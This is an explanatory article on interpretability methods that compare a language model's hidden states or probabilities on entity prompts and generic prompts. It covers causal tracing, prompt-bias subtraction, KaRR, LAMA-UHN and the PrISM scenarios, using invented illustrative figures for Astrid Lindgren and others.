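# Isolating what a language model knows about an entity by comparing specific and generic prompts

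## What a comparison with a generic prompt is meant to isolate

As a language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, it learns many facts about entities, meaning particular people, places, organisations and works. Researchers in interpretability, who study the inner workings of neural networks, may want to know where in the model a fact is stored, whether the model has learned it at all, or whether a procedure for deleting it has worked. Some of their methods compare the model's internal state on a prompt that names an entity with its state on a generic prompt, which omits the entity or replaces it with something unspecific. The difference between the two states should reflect what the model has learned about the entity.

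When a language model completes the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling a fact about the author that it stored during training. It may also have stored nothing about her and be making a name-based guess, since people with Swedish-looking names mostly come from Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) uses this prompt to illustrate the ambiguity. Because either process can produce the correct answer, researchers look at the model's internal states between the prompt and the answer.

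### Tokens, layers, hidden states and neurons

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name "Pietro Mennea", in an example from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea. The pieces of an entity's name are its name tokens. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and this list passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the larger model that Geva and colleagues studied by layer count (GPT-2 XL) and 28 in the other (GPT-J). The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

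new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, and Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe each neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the incoming hidden state and one that the neuron writes back. The neuron's activation is a single number that measures how strongly the pattern matches. The MLP output is the sum of the written vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A concept need not line up with one neuron, so many researchers describe hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks used to find more interpretable components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits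 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that plain MLP neurons give an equally sparse description.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the last token of "Lindgren" therefore cannot depend on the later words "was born in", which specify the attribute, while the hidden state at "in" can depend on the whole prompt. "The state after reading the prompt" is ambiguous until one specifies a token and a layer, and a comparison at the end of the name measures something different from a comparison at the end of the sentence.

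### How a model recalls a fact

The usual account of how language models recall facts goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second they added random noise to the name tokens at the input, which lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. In the third they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to see how much of that probability returned. Restoring the hidden state at the last name token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over a window of ten adjacent layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with only the attention outputs recovered at most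 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about an entity at the last token of its name.

Geva and colleagues then traced how information reaches the end of the sentence by blocking attention from the final token to the name tokens over a window of layers. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when the window lay in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this drop came at earlier layers. So information about the relation (the attribute that the prompt asks about) reaches the final token before information about the entity does.

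The hidden state at the last token of an entity's name holds a lot of information about the entity. Geva and colleagues converted this state into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Cancelling the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. The answer then reached the query's final token mostly through attention. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention update there had the eventual answer as its top word.

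In the running example, the early layers combine the pieces of "Astrid Lindgren" into a name. Early and middle layers add attributes at the name's last token, perhaps *author*, *Swedish* and *children's books*, regardless of the question that follows. Later layers carry "was born in" to the final token and extract the matching attribute.

Later work has kept this outline but qualified nearly every part of it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that the earliest attention layers in GPT-J have a strong effect at the last token of the name, and attributed this to recognising the name as a unit. The roles of attention and MLPs also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention modules contribute more to recall than the MLPs do.

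The idea that a fact sits in one place has been revised the most. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 prompts that each of two models answers correctly and froze the hidden states of the name tokens at successive layers. They treated the earliest layer at which freezing did no harm as the point where the attribute is ready. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They then tested which of the layers up to that point the model needs by feeding the others the states of a different entity, for example Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Nearly every fact needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For more than 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers was also enough.

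A result from a different kind of model supports the same conclusion. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first nine layers together recovered almost the whole effect (0.936), while restoring only the first layer's attention recovered 0.238 and restoring only the MLPs of the next eight layers recovered 0.781. The study also found a second peak in later layers, but this was an artefact of restoring ten layers at a time, as restoring those layers one by one had almost no effect. The number of layers restored together can therefore strongly affect where a fact appears to be located.

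Extraction is also less tidy than the outline suggests. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads read the entity and extract one type of attribute regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raises the score for "basketball". Other heads read only the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the entity is. The correct answer scores highest because heads of both kinds raise its score. Treating an answer's score as a sum of separate contributions makes subtraction look promising as a method.

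### The contrast vector and the additive assumption

The contrast vector is the hidden state for the entity prompt minus the hidden state for the generic prompt, at the same layer and at matching tokens:

d = h(entity prompt) − h(generic prompt)

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a difference of this form in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, with a second real entity as the baseline. They choose pairs of names with the same number of tokens so that the token positions line up.

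The comparison is meant to cancel everything the two prompts share. Researchers had already found that differences between word vectors can carry meaning in this way, with "king" minus "queen" close to "man" minus "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested such analogies on whole sequences. In small models trained on artificial sequences, the arithmetic ranked the right sequence first 99.2% of the time.

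For a contrast vector to isolate stored facts, the hidden state must be a sum of separate parts. This is the additive assumption. Written out in full, with a term for whatever the sum fails to capture, it reads:

h = base + wording + category + name + facts + interaction

Here "base" is the average over all prompts, "category" is the kind of thing named (a person, a city) and "name" is the effect of the letters and their associations. The strict version of the assumption sets the interaction to zero. Subtract a generic prompt with the same wording, and what is left is

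d = (difference in category) + (difference in name) + (difference in facts) + (difference in interaction)

The difference d equals the stored facts only if the generic prompt matches the entity prompt in category and name, adds no facts of its own, and has the same interaction term. Testing the last condition takes at least four prompts, with two entities each in two wordings. If the parts simply add up, the difference between Lindgren and Jane Austen at the final token will be the same vector after "was born in" as after "wrote books in", and any discrepancy is due to interaction.

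There is reason to expect interactions between parts of the prompt. "Astrid" on its own suggests a Scandinavian woman and "Lindgren" a Swedish family, but only the two together identify the woman who wrote *Pippi Longstocking*. A stored fact about her is therefore a response to the combination, although the formula assumes it is separate from "name". The wording can also interact with the entity, if later layers treat her birthplace differently when the question asks for it.

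Most measurements of interaction come from settings other than facts about entities, and they differ on how much it matters. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied two "timers" that models track at once, one for language and one for topic. Interaction made up 10.1% of the variance on average, compared with 5.2% in artificial data built to be exactly additive and about 50% with shuffled labels. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) compared an additive model of task and current token with one that includes their interaction. The additive model does well except in the late layers of two of the three experiments. This exception is a problem for the additive model because the answer takes shape in the late layers.

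*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports the result most favorable to additivity. When its experiments switched off three components in every combination, a purely additive model explained 57.2% of the variation in the effects, and adding all the interaction terms raised this only to 57.8%. But these are effects on the output, which can be additive even if the hidden states are not. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) gives evidence against additivity. It split the hidden states of words in six language models into a part for the word's class, a part for the individual word and an interaction. Only 11–24% of the interaction for part of speech lay in the directions spanned by the other two parts. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the interaction, but it does mean that most of the interaction can't be produced by recombining the separate parts.

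The additive assumption is thus a fair first approximation, and one that each experiment has to check for its own prompts and layers.

### One score, four baselines

This example uses invented figures, takes the assumption to hold exactly, and looks at a single number instead of a whole vector. The number is the model's score for "Sweden" after "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which is 4.3. The wording contributes 0.5, the fact that Lindgren is a person 0.3, her Swedish-sounding name 1.5, and the stored fact of her birthplace 2.0. The table shows what remains after subtracting the score that "Sweden" gets after each of four generic prompts. The last row assumes that Jane Austen's name and the facts about her neither raise nor lower the score for "Sweden".

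| Baseline | Its score for "Sweden" | Remainder | Question that the remainder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked subject (a blank before "was born in") | 0.5 | 3.8 | What does it add to have a subject at all? |
| "A writer was born in" | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 3.5 | What does this name add to an unnamed person? |
| An invented Swedish name | 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.5 = 2.3 | 2.0 | What does the model add for Lindgren beyond the look of her name? |
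| Another known author (Jane Austen) | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 3.5 | How does Lindgren differ from Austen? |

Only the comparison with the invented Swedish name isolates the stored fact. Masking the subject leaves 3.8, nearly twice as much, and a researcher who took that figure as the model's knowledge of Lindgren would also be counting the effect of how her name sounds. Even the invented name works only if it suggests Swedish about as strongly as hers does. A name that looks as much Danish as Swedish might contribute 0.9 where hers contributes 1.5, and the remainder would grow to 2.6 with no change in what the model knows.

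Subtracting a baseline entity's score also subtracts the effect of whatever the model knows about that entity. Austen leaves the same 3.5 as "a writer" only because of the assumption made about her. If the baseline is instead Selma Lagerlöf, a Swedish novelist whose name and birthplace would raise the score for "Sweden" as much as Lindgren's do, the remainder is zero, although the model knows where both women were born. If the baseline is Austen and the model's knowledge that she was English lowers her score for "Sweden" by 1.0, the remainder is 4.5, more than Lindgren's entire score.

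Using "a writer" as the baseline causes another problem when comparing hidden states. The word "writer" hardly matters for the score of "Sweden", but the model may well have stored the fact that Lindgren was a writer. Subtracting this baseline to get a contrast vector removes that fact along with the category.

An interaction would not affect all the rows equally either. Suppose 0.4 of the 1.5 arises only when a Swedish-sounding name appears with a question about birthplace. Only the baseline with the invented Swedish name shares this combination, so subtracting it removes the 0.4, while subtracting any of the other three leaves it in. Treating scores as sums is also slightly inaccurate. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the model rescales the final hidden state by its size before computing scores, so the same contribution can count slightly more in one prompt than in another.

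None of this makes three of the baselines wrong. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the equivalent point about experiments that alter a prompt and measure what changes inside the model, where each alteration traces only the properties it changes. The guide recommends narrow changes for exploring what a component does and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis. The choice of baseline, and the further control experiments it requires, depend on the claim the researcher wants to make.

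### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A contrast vector can at best show that a hidden state contains information. Researchers have three main ways of finding out whether the model uses that information.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of copying a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether "Paris" becomes more likely. Steering adds a vector, such as a contrast vector, to the hidden states while the model runs. Ablation suppresses or reverses a component's activity to see what the model can no longer do. Geva and colleagues set the outputs of whole sublayers to zero, while Yona and colleagues multiply the activation of a single neuron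 by a negative number.

In ordinary runs, the information present in a model doesn't always match what it needs to answer the question. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where attention extracted the right answer and measured how highly that answer already ranked at the last name token. Its average rank was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000, so the information was present, but a further step was needed to make it the answer. The model can also extract an attribute that is irrelevant to the question, as with the head that promotes "basketball" in reply to a question about Michael Jordan's country.

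Interventions also have limits. A successful patch shows that a state can drive the answer, but not that it does so in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues report that deeper layers work as backup routes when the experiment forces the model through them, but say it remains unclear whether the model normally uses them. Steering can push the hidden states into regions that ordinary text never reaches. Ablation can miss a route that the model normally relies on, because the model may still answer through a spare one.

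Even for a single hidden state, different tests can give different answers. Hochman and colleagues replaced the name's hidden state with that of another entity, starting at the layer where the attribute was ready, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving the right answer in 99.5% of cases. When they did the opposite, keeping the original state for the later layers and giving all the earlier ones the wrong entity, the model still failed in 44.5% of cases. In those cases, it also needed information that the earlier layers had passed to the rest of the sentence.

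## Subtracting the answer a prompt gives without a name

The simplest generic prompt keeps the sentence and blanks out the name. Models still give some answers a much higher probability than others, which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) call prompt bias in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*. They tested several models, including BERT-base, a masked language model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. When X and Y are both blank in "X is affiliated with the Y religion", BERT-base gives "Christian" a probability as high as 90% for Y. It still answers "Christian" when X is "Albanians", but the answer changes to "Muslim" once Xu and colleagues subtract the effect of the prompt.

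### How strong the bias is

Most measurements of prompt bias use LAMA, a collection of factual questions from 2019. Its main part covers 41 relations, each with up to 1,000 facts and a hand-written prompt such as "X was born in Y". Some answers are correct far more often than others. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, point out that French is the correct answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. Ignoring the name and always giving the relation's most common answer in separate data gets 17.3% of LAMA right. A prompt that favours common answers will therefore score well even if the model knows little.

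Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, to see how much this matters. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but within each relation every answer is correct equally often. A model that knew the facts would give a very different distribution of answers on each dataset, but BERT-large's distributions were similar. In more than half of the relations, its answer frequencies on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.8. On WIKI-UNI, the five most common correct answers to a relation cover 7.78% of the questions on average, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 52.18%. Its accuracy with hand-written prompts was 30.36% on LAMA and 16.47% on WIKI-UNI.

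Cao and colleagues then masked the names and compared the resulting probabilities with the answers BERT gave with the names visible. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They conclude that BERT mostly guesses from the prompt, with moderate guidance from the name. But these correlations compare overall frequencies, and a name can change many individual answers without changing the totals much. In Xu and colleagues' test of BERT-base, always giving the answer the model ranks highest from the prompt alone gets only about 1% of WIKI-UNI right, so names contribute a good deal to BERT's accuracy there.

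The bias also explains why some prompts look better than others. When Cao and colleagues compared prompts for where a person worked, "X used to work in Y" scored 11.01% on LAMA and "X was born in Y" scored 40.25%, although the second is about birthplace. It scored higher because the answers it makes likely without a name are closer to those common in LAMA. Prompts that a program has optimised on example facts can carry even more information of their own. Zhong and colleagues found that such prompts extract some correct "facts" from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

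Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, call the same preference object bias, "object" being the technical term for the answer in a fact. They mask the name, take the ten highest-scoring answers, convert their scores into probabilities p that sum to one, and compute the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

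Entropy is highest when all ten answers are equally likely. Wang and colleagues put this maximum at about 2.305, which fits the natural logarithm (ln 10 ≈ 2.303), although their printed formula uses base 2. LAMA's hand-written prompts have an average entropy of 2.077 over the 41 relations, equivalent to about eight equally likely answers. P-tuning, which optimises the prompt as lists of numbers instead of words, averages 1.754, equivalent to fewer than six. The correct answer's rank when the prompt includes the name also correlates with its rank when the name is left out, at 0.260 for the hand-written prompts and 0.432 for P-tuning. Among the questions that P-tuning gets wrong, the correlation rises to 0.479, which suggests that the bias causes some of the errors.

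An even spread of answers is the ideal under both this measure and the one Xu and colleagues use, the distance from a uniform distribution. That ideal is questionable, since an unnamed person is more likely to come from London than from Vaduz, and a model that reflects this has learned something true. But the bias is a problem for anyone counting what the model knows about particular people, because it produces correct answers without any such knowledge.

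### Subtracting the hidden states

Xu and colleagues' correction uses two runs of the model:

1. Run the prompt with the name in it and record the final hidden state at the position of the answer.
2. Replace the name with a mask, run the prompt again and record the hidden state at the same position.
3. Subtract the second hidden state from the first.
4. Convert the difference into scores with the model's own output layer, and choose the highest-scoring answer from a list of candidates of the right type, such as all the cities in the vocabulary.

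In symbols, with E for the output layer:

d = h(name in prompt) − h(mask in prompt)

answer = the candidate with the highest score in E(d)

The contrast vector d uses the prompt with the name masked as its baseline. Xu and colleagues subtract the whole baseline state without rescaling it, so there is no coefficient to tune. They use the final layer because the scores are a linear function of its output.

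They tested the method on BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large (another masked model), with hand-written prompts and three kinds of prompt that programs had found or optimised. They also tried two kinds of prompt on Llama 2 7B. This model writes from left to right and has no mask token, so they used "N/A" for the name, moved the answer to the end of the sentence where necessary, and repeated the subtraction for each token in answers with more than one token. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent, before and after subtraction. OptiPrompt is an optimised prompt, and LAMA-UHN is LAMA without the facts that are easy to guess from the name.

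| Model and prompts | WIKI-UNI | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 20.0 → 24.2 | 37.1 → 32.4 | 27.2 → 22.5 |
| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 23.1 → 25.7 | 49.7 → 34.1 | 39.8 → 23.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, hand-written | 20.1 → 24.0 | 36.4 → 30.7 | 28.3 → 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 27.5 → 31.9 | 51.9 → 48.4 | 46.7 → 43.5 |

For every model and prompt, accuracy rose by between 2.6 and 4.6 points on WIKI-UNI and fell on the two uneven datasets. Xu and colleagues think the models had got the lost answers right because of the prompt's bias rather than knowledge. They show that the losses come mostly from questions whose correct answer the prompt favours. For the optimised prompts, these questions account for up to about 90% of the losses. When they dropped every question whose correct answer was among the 32 that the prompt favoured most, subtraction improved accuracy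 on LAMA too, by as much as 10.8 points.

The second result is weaker evidence than it seems because it excludes the questions that subtraction harms most. Subtraction lowers the scores of the answers the prompt favours, so it mostly causes errors where one of those answers is correct. Neither result shows that the correct answers lost through subtraction were guesses. A model may know that a French politician's native language is French and still get the question wrong after subtraction, because the prompt also favours French.

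### Dividing probabilities

The output layer is linear, so an answer's score in E(d) is its score with the name minus its score with the mask, apart from any constant that the layer adds. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Subtracting them therefore amounts to dividing the probabilities, and the method ranks the answers by

P(answer | name in prompt) / P(answer | mask in prompt)

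Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already used this ratio in *Calibrate Before Use*, where they called it contextual calibration. They give the model an input that is supposed to have no content, such as "N/A", and divide each answer's original probability by its probability after that input. For choosing an answer, Xu and colleagues' work on hidden states uses nearly the same calculation, though they present it as a departure from contextual calibration. Their method also produces a vector that researchers can use for other purposes.

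Zhao and colleagues aimed to improve GPT-3's answers rather than measure its knowledge. For LAMA, they used baselines such as "N/A was born in" and let the model answer with any token. Accuracy rose from 14.0% to 22.7% in the smallest GPT-3 they tested and from 23.5% to 30.1% in the largest. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed at 42.5% in the smallest model and went from 63.8% to 63.6% in the largest. The examples may have some of the same effect as the baseline, since Cao and colleagues found that in BERT they mainly help the model give an answer of the right type.

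Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, use the ratio to test whether a model knows a fact. Their score, KaRR, is the geometric mean of two ratios. The first divides the probability of the correct answer by its average probability when the same question is about other entities. The second divides it by its average probability when the question is about other relations of the same entity. All the probabilities take into account many alternative names and phrasings.

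Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.60 as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, an average of 0.02 as the birthplace of other people, and an average of 0.05 after other statements about Lindgren, such as "Astrid Lindgren married". Then

0.60 / 0.02 = 30,  0.60 / 0.05 = 12,  KaRR = √(30 × 12) ≈ 19

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score exceeds 22, so this one doesn't count, although the model is more likely than not to answer correctly. They chose the threshold so that the share of facts GPT2-XL "knows" matches human raters' judgement on a sample of 200, then applied it to all 20 models in their study.

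Ratios also penalize common answers. The next table adds two invented rows for Ernest Hemingway, who was born in the United States and lived in Cuba for many years.

| Possible birthplace | With the name | Without the name | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindgren: Sweden | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.58 |
| Hemingway: United States | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Hemingway: Cuba | 0.04 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.038 |

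The model gives the right answer for Hemingway a probability of 0.90, but ranking by ratio selects Cuba. "United States" already has a probability of 0.30 without a name, so its ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if the name raises that probability to 1. Dong and colleagues say that subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing them would change only the threshold. In the table, the order changes too, with the American birthplace ranking above the Swedish one by difference and far below it by ratio.

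This also explains the pattern in Xu and colleagues' results. By Bayes' rule, dividing an answer's probability by its probability without the name gives the best guess when all answers are equally common. Answers are equally common in WIKI-UNI but not in LAMA, so one would expect accuracy to rise on WIKI-UNI and fall on LAMA, whatever the model knows.

KaRR still measures knowledge better than checking the model's top answer does. On 410 facts, its scores for GPT2-XL had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for the top answer. Dong and colleagues also replaced correct answers with false ones to which GPT2-XL assigns high probability when the prompt contains no name. KaRR misclassified 1.94% of these false facts as known. A plain average of the answer's probability over several phrasings misclassified none of them, but it also identified less than half as many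 true facts as KaRR did.

### Whether a masked name is a neutral baseline

The subtraction depends on the additive assumption, and a masked name is also an odd input. BERT may treat the blank before "was born in" as a likely "He" or "She", in which case the baseline is the answer for a pronoun. The number of masks could matter too. Xu and colleagues replace the name with a single mask, while Wang and colleagues use one mask for each token in the name.

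The choice of baseline affects accuracy. In a sentiment task of Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." An input can also have unintended content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) discusses tasks in which the model classifies whether one text follows from another. With "N/A" in both places the two texts match, so the model tends to predict that the second follows from the first. Zhou and colleagues therefore average the model's output over a batch of real inputs, which gave better results on classification tasks. KaRR also averages, over other entities, but the result then depends on who is in the sample, as it did with Austen and Lagerlöf. Xu and colleagues themselves write that masking may not be the best way to estimate the bias.

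Researchers who control the training data can avoid the problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) compares the scores of models trained on biographies with the best score a model could reach without knowing anything about the individual. Nobody can calculate that best score for a model trained on ordinary web text.

No results for masked-name subtraction seem to have been published on any model newer than Llama 2 (2023). Llama 2 gained as much on WIKI-UNI as the BERT models did, so the bias was still present then, but its size in current models is unknown. More recent papers take up related ideas. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge of a fact by how reliably a model scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, so it compares answers to one question instead of comparing prompts. *PromptNCE* (2026) estimates the logarithm of a probability ratio like the one above, using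 only prompts that ask the model to pick the true answer from a list of alternatives.

Even a perfectly neutral mask would leave name-based guesses in the result. Dong and colleagues' test with false facts cannot detect them because it uses answers made likely by the prompt, not by the name. One of Xu and colleagues' successes may be such a guess. Subtraction changes BERT-base's answer for the developer of iChat from Intel to Apple, but the model could have got Apple from the "i" in the name.

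## Separating recalled facts from guesses based on the name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates name-based guesses with a quiz. A contestant correctly answers that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian, which suggests that the first answer may also have been a guess based on the name. BERT-base gives the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answers Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

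### Removing the questions that a name gives away

To measure how much names help, Poerner and colleagues deleted questions with helpful names from the factual part of LAMA. They called the result LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". It uses two rules:

1. Delete a question if the entity's name contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains its manufacturer. This rule removes 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
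2. For questions about a person's language, nationality, birthplace or place of death, split the name at the spaces and test each part separately. BERT completes a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language:". If the correct answer to the original question is among BERT's top three for either part, delete the question. Tommy Nilsson's native language goes because BERT ranks Swedish first for "Nilsson".

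The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the relations. For the last row, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name tokens with a single vector for the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so that BERT's input no longer contained the name.

| Model | LAMA | After rule 1 | After both rules (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
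| BERT-base with entity vectors | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT-base loses nearly a third of its accuracy, while the version with entity vectors loses less than one point. The comparison matters because the deleted questions might simply have been about better-known people. For native language, the rules cut 977 questions to 415, and BERT-base's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 45.8%, so it had answered about 92% of the deleted questions correctly. The version with entity vectors answered about 89% of the deleted questions and 82% of the remaining ones correctly. The deleted questions were therefore only slightly easier for a model that couldn't read the names, and most of BERT-base's drop comes from losing the clues in the names.

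Adding knowledge to a model during training doesn't remove this dependence. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists several such models, which also do much worse on LAMA-UHN than on LAMA. CoLAKE, for example, falls from 28.8% to 20.4% on the largest group of questions.

LAMA-UHN gives a fairer score for a model as a whole, but it can't show how the model arrived at a particular answer. Its rules delete the question about Jean Marais even if the model has stored facts about him. They also keep questions whose correct answer is the one the prompt's wording favours, so BERT can still get a native language right by answering French.

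### The four scenarios of PrISM

Saynova and colleagues sort individual predictions instead. Their method, PrISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), collects examples of four situations:

- **Generic language modelling:** the model continues a text without stating a fact.
- **Guesswork:** it gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but without confidence.
- **Heuristics recall:** it answers confidently by using a shortcut, such as the look of a name.
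- **Exact fact recall:** it has stored the fact and retrieves it.

Three tests separate these situations. The first checks whether the model is completing a fact at all. The prompt must be factual, and the answer must be of the right type.

The second test is confidence, which Saynova and colleagues measure by consistency across paraphrases. They use at least five wordings for each of seven relations, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from". An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as unconfident if it is in the top three for only one.

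The third test is whether the answer depends on a shortcut. Saynova and colleagues look for three kinds:

- **Overlap:** the answer matches part of the name, as when Llama 2 7B completes "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim".
- **Name bias:** the answer is among the model's top ten after "X is a common name in the following country:", or the same sentence about cities.
- **Prompt bias:** the answer is among the top ten when "He", "She", "It" or a phrase such as "The city" replaces the name.

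The check for prompt bias uses a generic prompt, as subtraction does, but to exclude examples and not to correct them.

The model may not use a shortcut even when one is available, so PrISM also estimates whether the model could have memorised the fact. It uses 2019 traffic to the entity's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often the entity appears in training data, with a threshold of 1,000 views. The table shows how the tests combine, with examples from GPT-2 XL.

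| Scenario | Entity | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Subject of a Wikipedia article | Next word is not a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → "singles" |
| Guesswork | Real, at most 1,000 views | Answer appears for one wording only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented | Confident, exactly one kind of shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
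| Exact fact recall | Real, at least 1,000 views | Confident, correct, no shortcut found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Because models differ in what they have memorised, Saynova and colleagues built a separate dataset for each of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The strict requirements leave few clear cases of recall. GPT-2 XL's dataset has 1,322 recall prompts, but they cover only 191 different facts. Llama 2 13B's dataset covers 601.

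PrISM leaves out cases where a stored fact and the name itself both suggest the same answer, although these are the cases that most need explaining. Astrid Lindgren, for example, would probably not appear in its datasets. She is real, so she can't be an example of heuristics recall, and if the model associates her name with Sweden, she can't be an example of exact fact recall either.

### What happens inside the model in each scenario

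Saynova and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments on these examples. For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore procedure, they expressed each result as a share of the probability that the noise had removed, so that every example counted equally. The other experiment was Geva and colleagues' test of blocking the final token's attention. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, including the largest falls in the answer's probability.

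| Scenario | Most important states in causal tracing | Fall after blocking the name | Fall after blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Final token, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Final token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | None stands out | Little or none | 20% |
| Exact fact recall | MLPs at the last name token, middle layers | 80% | 15–45% |

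Only exact fact recall shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues took as evidence of stored facts. Causal tracing gave similar results for the Llama 2 models.

In the second experiment, Saynova and colleagues also looked for the point at which the eventual answer becomes the top word of an attention or MLP output. For exact fact recall, this happened more often than in the earlier study. For heuristics recall, it happened mainly in the MLPs at the final token. In guesswork it was rare, and the answer was often only among the top ten words, so the researchers suggested that late MLPs raise it gradually.

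In the table, blocking attention to the name hardly lowers the answer's probability, which is puzzling because a guess based on a name must use the name. Part of the reason is that the row combines two kinds of shortcut, name bias and prompt bias. When Saynova and colleagues separated them, blocking the name slightly lowered the probability for name bias and clearly raised it for prompt bias. They don't explain why the effect for name bias was so small. Information about the name may reach the final token through the words in between, a route this test doesn't block.

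Averaging over a mixture of scenarios hides these differences. Saynova and colleagues combined 330 examples of exact fact recall, 340 of heuristics recall and 330 of guesswork, and causal tracing again identified the middle MLPs at the last name token. A researcher who saw only this average would conclude that facts come from those layers, although 67% of the examples don't show the pattern when examined separately. To use invented figures, if restoring a state recovers 0.30 of the lost probability in a third of the examples and 0.03 in the rest, the average is 0.12, which is not typical of either group. Without the adjustment that weights examples equally, exact fact recall dominates the average even more.

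Earlier experiments may have mixed recalled facts with guesses. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, a dataset used in many studies of recall. They found a possible shortcut in 510 of them: prompt bias in 335, name bias in 155 and both in 20. About 365 of the 1,209 concerned entities so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. That left about 478 likely cases of exact fact recall, fewer than half. They don't claim that this mixture produced the earlier results.

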